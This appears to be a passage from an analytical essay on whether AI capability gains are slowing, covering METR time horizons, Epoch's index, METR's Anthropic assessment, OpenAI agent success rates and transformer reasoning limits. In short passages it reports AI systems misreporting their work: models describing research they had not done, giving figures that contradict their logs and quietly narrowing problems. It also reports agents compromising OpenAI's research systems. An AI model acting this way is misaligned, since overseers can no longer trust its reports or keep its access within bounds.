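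The people that METR times are also new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced maintainer only minutes.

### The trend in task length

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The same measurement on SWE-bench Verified gave a shorter doubling time.

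In January 2026 METR published version 1.1, which has 228 tasks and increases the number that are eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR calculated doubling times from three starting points.

| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

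Both versions show faster growth in recent years than over the whole period. Version 1.1's confidence interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, while the first version's interval for all models since 2019 is 162 to 223 days.

The differences between the two versions arose because METR changed the tasks, so they don't show that AI sped up. On the new tasks, the horizons of two early GPT-4 releases fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper, although the models had not changed. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the doubling time by a few weeks.

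On November 20, 2026, METR published another update, with tasks that would take people far longer and some that were more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is between the January estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement.

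Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1, had already estimated that rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Its author expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. The forecast period has another year left, but the November figure does not support the forecast so far. A trend fitted to several years of models could still hide a slowdown in the last few months.

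METR considers an exponential curve the best description of the data and has seen no sign of the growth levelling off. It is still hard to predict from this when growth might level off, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, and tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will flatten.

These figures measure progress per year, whereas the sceptic's claim is about progress per generation. In version 1.1, the horizon rose 61-fold in 29 months, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4's first release in March 2023 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI began its next generation, GPT-6, 13 months later. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about twelvefold in that time. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 could thus be much smaller than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though progress per year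 was faster. If developers release generations more often, each one could improve less, as the sceptic claims, without progress slowing down.

### How reliable the trend is

Individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

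METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, much as percentage scores become less informative near 100%, so the longer tasks in the November update matter. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks, and concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. This objection is stronger against the length of the horizons than against their growth. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

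*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

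An error that grows with the length of the task could still change the trend. If METR happened to assign its best programmers to the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of the newest models, and true growth would be faster than its estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion, which gives Lewis's argument some support. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose with length much as METR assumes. Raising a model's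 horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, METR's time horizon rose from about 5 minutes to 60, doubling roughly every 80 days. From Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling roughly every 113 days. Progress slowed on METR's scale, but much of the earlier rise was in the easy range and none of the later rise was, so the later gain may have been just as large in terms of difficulty. With only three models and wide intervals, this is just an illustration of how progress could slow when measured by time horizon but not when measured by difficulty.

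Results from real work are less favourable. Naam finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Task length still grew, so this does not show that gains shrank, but it does suggest that METR's trend overstates how quickly agents are improving at a company's own research.

### Combining many tests

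The time horizon depends on one organisation's choice of tasks. Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many existing tests instead. Averaging the scores would not work, because old models never took the new tests and new models often skip the old ones. The organisation therefore fits one equation to all the available scores at once:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

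S is a model's predicted score on a test. C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model has the same C on every test it took, and a test has the same D and a for every model. The index can compare a model that took only easy tests with one that took only hard tests, as long as other models took some of both.

The equation also allows for scores flattening near the top. On any given test, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%, because both slightly more than double the odds of success. The index therefore has equal units in a sense, but Lewis's objection still applies. The units are equal because the equation defines them that way, and no measurement shows that doubling the odds takes the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

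Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress has sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these areas, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data without external tools. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. None of the four measures shows shrinking gains, but the acceleration may be narrower than the headline figures suggest.

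### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Outside testers usually see a model only after its release. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. The data included test results for three models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training them between July and October and gave METR the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with staff.

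METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate of 1.9 times mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that this did not happen because computing power for training had started to grow faster. Anthropic was using more of it, but a faster increase in chips could not explain the change. METR's best guess, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research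 breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

If METR is right, diminishing returns to computing power have not slowed Anthropic's progress, because better methods have more than made up for them. METR also looked for limits in algorithms, data and computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant limits or strong diminishing returns. METR is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the investigation.

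There are several reasons for caution. The index covers only tasks that a program or a language model can mark, so it may exaggerate how much the models improved at other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention disagreements within METR's team. The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

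The largest difficulty is that outsiders cannot check the work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report of about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

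METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that it did not believe its models had reached a threshold it had set, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR found that the report understated the acceleration. This disagreement makes it less likely that METR simply repeated the company's view, but members of the public still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

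### One jump or a steeper trend?

TheZvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. If they are right, later models would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, rather than pulling further and further away from the old trend as they would in a lasting acceleration.

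*Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, suggests a possible reason for a one-time jump. According to leaked information, Mythos belonged to a new class of Anthropic models, larger than Opus. If Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power to catch up, progress could slow again once its spending returned to the normal trend. But the analysis estimates that Mythos used roughly as much computing power as the industry's long-term trend would predict, so the model was not unusually large for its time, though it may have been for Anthropic. The analysis also raises the possibility that Anthropic's models do especially well on the tests the company uses internally, which would make its own index rise faster than Epoch AI's.

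A jump near the end of a short series can look like a change in slope. If an analyst fits one line to the models before October 2025 and another to the models after it, one exceptionally good late model will tilt the second line upward. Anthropic's published estimate for Haiku 5.5, which put progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate, could therefore partly reflect a single model, Mythos.

The unreleased models are the best evidence against this reading. Adding them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a return to the old rate after Mythos should have lowered it. TheZvi thinks they rule out the single-jump account. They weaken it considerably, but there are only three of them, and all the scores come from Anthropic's own index. If Anthropic releases the models, Epoch AI could provide a stronger test by scoring them on its own index.

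### The same task with two models

Experiments with people avoid some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a preliminary note from November 30, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked all participants to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active working time.

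Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Hours of a person's work are easy to interpret, whatever the right scale for capability is. Random assignment also makes it less likely that the difference arose because better programmers had the better model.

The pilot covered only one task, and the running time of a script is easy to measure automatically, so the result may not apply to research that is harder to judge. The pilot also compared only two models, so it measured only one gain. To find out whether gains are shrinking, METR would have to repeat the experiment on the same task with at least one more generation.

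## Do the gains carry over to work that has no automatic check?

In most of the tests that show steady or accelerating progress, a program marks the answers. A sceptic could therefore make a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning makes models better at tasks a program can mark, but not much better at other tasks. Benchmark scores could then keep rising without much improvement elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, for instance, see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

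Building software includes work that automatic tests can check and work that they can't. Suppose an online shop that sells only in dollars needs a program to calculate its prices. One version treats every price as a dollar amount, and another stores a currency with each price. Both pass the same tests within seconds. If the shop starts selling abroad two years later, the first version will need changes in hundreds of places, but if it never does, the extra work on the second version was wasted. The developer can't determine which design is better by running tests when the program is written.

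### Why a quick check makes training easier

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their scores. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. Training therefore needs a great many correct scores that are quick and cheap to produce.

If a set of tests takes ten seconds to run, one machine can check 8,640 attempts in a day. But finding out how well a design holds up over two years takes two years, however many machines the developer has. The developer would also have to maintain a separate copy of the system for each attempt.

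Errors in the scores also make training less efficient. Suppose a grader makes random mistakes and is right two times in three. On average, each wrong score cancels a right one, so only a third of the signal is left. Noise averages out in proportion to the square root of the number of attempts, so training would need about nine times as many attempts to learn as reliably. Systematic mistakes do more harm. If the grader gives higher scores to confident reports, further training will make the reports more confident whether or not they are right.

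Gains could still spread in two ways. A model that learns from programming tasks to divide a problem into parts and recheck its work may do the same when it plans a project. Developers can also have a language model grade open-ended work against written criteria, which gives them a quick score to train on where no test exists. How well the grading model can judge limits this training.

Gains may not spread even to every task that a program can score. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML and suggests this may be because developers have not focused reinforcement learning on tests without external tools. This is only weak evidence, because there are few early results.

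### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed, without human help, at tasks its own researchers give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more OpenAI results reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

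| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running trained models for users) | 25% |

Answers to colleagues' questions rank above software on this list. If automatic checks mattered most, software would be near the top and those answers near the bottom. OpenAI's broader categories show the same pattern, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar.

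This counts against the simple version of the sceptical claim, but it has other possible explanations. Answering a question may take a person minutes, while changing serving code may take days. A vague answer can also pass as a success more easily than a program that crashes. Automatic checks catch only some of the faults in serving code, since others appear only when many machines are handling real traffic. OpenAI's code is also private, so models have trained on little of it. Gu gave the same explanation for failures on company software.

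Some evidence of the agents' usefulness does not depend on how OpenAI defines success. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that researchers were posting less often in a main internal channel for technical help. Attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team had stopped holding them. The agents' answers to such questions are not checked automatically, but researchers evidently find them good enough to replace a colleague's help.

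For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent review records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and judge whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out makes the remaining results more trustworthy, but it probably removes much of the work that the sceptical claim is about, because tasks with no clear outcome are also hard to mark.

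EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise from March to October does not measure the improvement in the models alone. The figures understate that improvement if researchers moved on to harder tasks as the agents got better, and overstate it if researchers learned which requests to avoid.

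OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

Researchers also kept most of the open-ended decisions. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' text. According to iXBT, staff who worked on safety and post-training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers still thought they were better than the models at choosing promising directions, though one pretraining specialist was not at all sure this would last. OpenAI's success rates therefore come from real work, but mostly from the parts people were willing to delegate.

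### Work that people judge

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, and people judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, and they answer "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate the organisation's jobs.

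A model can meet 65% of the criteria and still produce work that someone may have to redo from the start, such as a research article with good charts and clear prose that misreads the data. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and four others. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

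These results show that a model can lead the index and still fall short of a competent employee, but progress on the index may still be relevant to such work. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best models in the October test, also shared first place on the index that month. To find out whether gains carry over, Epoch AI would need to give the same tasks to several generations of models and see whether scores on the tasks rise with scores on the index.

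METR's update of November 20, by Kinniment and colleagues, also covered tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can hold if a competent proposal is enough to clear the bar, but a design is useful only if METR would adopt it. On that reading, models improved over the year at work that no program can mark, but not enough to save METR's researchers any effort.

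In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters beyond philosophy because a model used as a grader in training also has to score open-ended work. If it judges arguments worse than people do, a model trained on its scores will learn some of its mistakes. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, which Inc. Russia describes, gives some idea of how new models compare with older ones on open-ended research. Ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 unsolved problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Nine AI systems each wrote a paper on every problem, with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the specialists had set.

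About 114 papers failed a check of scientific integrity. Most often, the papers described work the models had not done. Some gave figures that contradicted the models' logs, and in 21 cases a model narrowed the problem without disclosing the change. Working for longer did not help much. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra, which did best, took a median of 1.3 hours.

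The newer models reported their work more honestly than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six papers that passed the integrity check, and GPT-6 Astra wrote 11. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 wrote none that passed, and Opus 5.5 wrote four. If the sceptical claim were right, this kind of improvement should be small. However, GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and may have been lenient towards its own. Scientists who reviewed its verdicts agreed with it on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases, roughly the accuracy of the unreliable grader in the earlier example.

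### How large is the gap between benchmarks and real work?

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Ramez Naam tries to measure this gap in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He finds that the task length extrapolated from benchmarks at 80% success is roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its 16 minutes on real research tasks. For Google, the extrapolated length is roughly six hours, 41 times its nine minutes on real research tasks.

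The benchmark figures are estimates. The longest horizon on METR's chart is the four hours mentioned earlier, reached by Claude Mythos Preview. For newer models, Naam uses a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using the measured four hours instead would make the gaps about 15-fold and 27-fold, but it would compare an older model with newer ones.

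Differences in how quickly people work could explain most of the gap. If the companies' estimates reflect how long their own experts would take, and those experts are ten times as fast as the people METR times, the gap shrinks to about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. A tenfold difference is plausible, because outside contractors were slow on METR's own software.

The two sides also count success differently. In METR's tests, a program scores the finished attempt, and nobody interrupts the agent. In OpenAI's November figures, a task counts as an unaided success only if no person stepped in. But a researcher may step in to save time or because they changed the goal, even if the agent would have succeeded alone.

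Some real requests are also so ambiguous that no agent could satisfy them, and an 80% standard is very sensitive to these. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's fitted curve, that shortens the 80% horizon by more than half. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to about a fifth of its original length, and if more than 20% are, the agent cannot reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and finds that uncertainty about this adjustment does not much change the conclusions.

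The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between the tasks. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are unrealistic. The tasks involve no other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Lee adds that real tasks often depend on other people and other tasks, and that the goal may change along the way. These complications make real work harder for an agent without necessarily making it take a person much longer, so adjusting the human times would not remove their effect.

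The effect of the gap depends on whether agents improve as fast on real work as on benchmarks. If the tasks they can complete in real work stay 33 times shorter but lengthen at the same rate, real work lags benchmarks by a fixed time. With METR's estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, that lag is about five doublings, or 18 months. If the length of real tasks only doubled each year while the benchmark horizon grew tenfold, the 33-fold gap would grow to 165-fold within a year.

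Naam's argument that growth is also slower relies on OpenAI's results from June to October. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. By the five-point rule, their 80% horizon should double about every 3.7 months, so it should have slightly more than doubled from June to October, but on real tasks it grew far less.

Four months is a short period, and these were unusual months at OpenAI. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with tight restrictions. From August 7, it allowed staff to run Astra only in more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that teams had to change how they worked. The restrictions may have made it harder for agents to finish tasks they could have finished in June.

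The choice of an 80% standard also affects the result. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for March and its two for October, with each band of task lengths represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

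The length of task that agents could complete with 50% success doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, but the length they could complete with 80% success hardly grew. So agents may have become much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. For someone deciding whether to check an agent's code, reliability on short tasks matters more than the longest task the agent can sometimes finish.

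The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would have been about six minutes, and the horizon's growth would have been nearly threefold. Naam uses OpenAI's monthly results for tasks of several lengths, which are a better basis than two bands. Even so, the evidence that AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks is much stronger than the evidence that it is improving more slowly on real work.

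## Does the transformer put a ceiling on reasoning?

If the sceptic's fifth premise is right, the transformer itself causes the gap between benchmarks and real work, so better training will not close it. Lunt bases the argument for this premise on how a transformer produces each token.

The network turns each token in the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a block of simple units then recalculates each hidden state. After the top layer, the last token's hidden state gives the probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, which stays in the text, and the next pass through the layers begins. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum.

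### Lunt's argument

Lunt divides human thought into shallow and deep thinking. Shallow thinking is recall and step-by-step processing, including arithmetic of any difficulty. Deep thinking is unconscious and makes new connections, producing clever jokes, business ideas and scientific breakthroughs. Lunt compares this distinction to the one in computer science between checking a solution and finding one. In Lunt's view, language models have become much better at shallow thinking and hardly any better at deep thinking, for four reasons.

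- **Few steps per token.** A network with 96 layers cannot solve, within a single token, a problem that needs many more than 96 steps in sequence.
- **No way back.** Information only moves up through the layers. Someone exploring ideas can abandon a bad path and return to an earlier point, but a model cannot go back to an earlier layer.
- **Lost working memory.** After each token, the network's intermediate results disappear and only the text remains. Lunt imagines a person who has to write down one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything else about the problem.
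- **Many partial copies of one idea.** GPT-3 is 49,152 units wide at its widest, which leaves room to memorise patterns instead of finding the general rule behind them. It might learn that correlation is not causation once for psychology and again for software experiments, without connecting the two.

A chain of thought lets a model write that an approach has failed and try another, but Lunt calls this a hack because one word cannot hold everything the network had computed. Lunt says the whole argument rests on intuition from using the models for real programming.

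### What a model keeps between tokens

The claim about working memory is wrong. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the standard design, in which the model can attend to all its previous hidden states at every step. In practice, the software stores the numbers that attention needs from each layer and reuses them for every later token. For GPT-3, this is about 2.4 million numbers per token. The person in Lunt's comparison would therefore keep detailed notes from every ten-second session, as well as the word.

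The transformer does restrict reasoning, but more narrowly. As *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains, each layer can read only what the layer below it has produced. A result from the top layer can't go back to the bottom layer for more work unless the model writes it down as a token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 17 bits. A model can carry many partial results forward, but any calculation with more steps than the network has layers has to pass through the text.

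A chain of thought also lets the model return to an earlier idea, even though it cannot return to an earlier layer within a single pass. The model can still read the hidden states from its first attempt.

### What one pass cannot compute

Computer scientists model a single pass through a transformer as a circuit of fixed depth, whose gates can take any number of inputs and compute their majority vote. The problems that such circuits can solve at a reasonable size form a class called TC⁰. If standard conjectures hold, this class excludes some simple tasks, such as working out whether you can get from one point to another in a network of one-way streets.

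Another such task is keeping track of a changing arrangement, such as the order of five cups in a row after each of a list of rearrangements. He and colleagues trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this, with 60 possible rearrangements and lists of 8 to 128 of them. Models that wrote down the order after every rearrangement gave the right final order at every length. When the researchers erased these written steps and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to that of a random guess, 1 in 60. Models that had learned to answer without writing out steps could handle only short lists, though extra layers let them handle somewhat longer ones.

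Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. The gain depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need very little memory (an amount proportional to log n) |
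| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, including the cups, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n (such as n² or n³) | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, producing one token for each of the machine's steps. Attention finds the last token that wrote to the memory cell the machine is now reading. The construction assumes an idealised form of attention, small changes to the usual design, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. The upper limits in the table hold without these design changes. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues found that a chain of thought also helps with inherently sequential problems when precision is finite.

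Lunt's own example is the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, the sequence goes 82, 41, 124 and so on, climbing as high as 9,232 before it reaches 1 after 111 steps. Lunt is right that a model could not work out the answer, 111, in one pass unless it had memorised it. But it can write one line per step, with the new number and a running count, and each line needs only simple arithmetic. At ten tokens a line, the model makes about 1,100 passes and uses more than 100,000 layers in sequence. By Lunt's definition this is still shallow thinking, so the example shows only that the 96-layer limit doesn't apply to the whole answer.

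The theorem also weakens the case for replacing the transformer. Any digital computer that runs for polynomial time can solve only problems in P, so a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself, would have the same limit. It might still be faster or easier to train. If deep thinking resembles searching for solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, no known architecture avoids that difficulty.

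However, the theorem shows only that some setting of the weights would solve each problem in P, and training may never find that setting. The model could also need far too many tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes will often be impractical. The negative results concern inputs that grow without limit, so a network with 96 layers may still handle every input that matters in practice.

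In practice, models depend heavily on what they write. In experiments by He and colleagues on two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought of open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. The models therefore owe most of their accuracy on these problems to the chain of thought, so the word "hack" understates its role.

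### Multiplication and memorised patterns

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence of a ceiling on learned ability. The paper tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

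The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the full working. Much longer training, including one run that cost $50,000, did not help. The model was more likely to be right when parts of the calculation had appeared in its training data. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. This is good evidence for Lunt's claim that models store patterns where a person would learn a rule.

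It is weaker evidence that the architecture caused the failures. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can, in principle, express all three tasks, so the limit on depth does not explain the failures. The models they tested also came before reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. There is a real limit on what a model can compute in a single pass, but it has risen for multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that by July 2026 most models solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any working, although five-digit multiplication without working was still too hard for the best of them.

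### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested the newer reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers took 25 samples for each model and puzzle size, allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

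Models without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models, or sometimes better, on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. Near that point they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method made almost no difference. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, took the results as further proof that such models cannot reason reliably beyond what they have seen in training.

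*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply, though The Decoder reports that it was never meant as a genuine rebuttal. Its best point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Apple dropped those cases from its revised paper but still found failures with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

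Lawsen also argued that models ran out of tokens or chose to stop. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves enough for 12 disks, so it cannot explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that models misjudge how many tokens they have. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first illegal move came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

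In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. Such programs are common in textbooks, so the models may have been recalling one. Apple's researchers objected that using tools shows nothing about a model's own reasoning, just as using a calculator shows nothing about a student's. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge the model without the tools that come with it. Chan's standard is more relevant to building software, since coding agents can always run a program.

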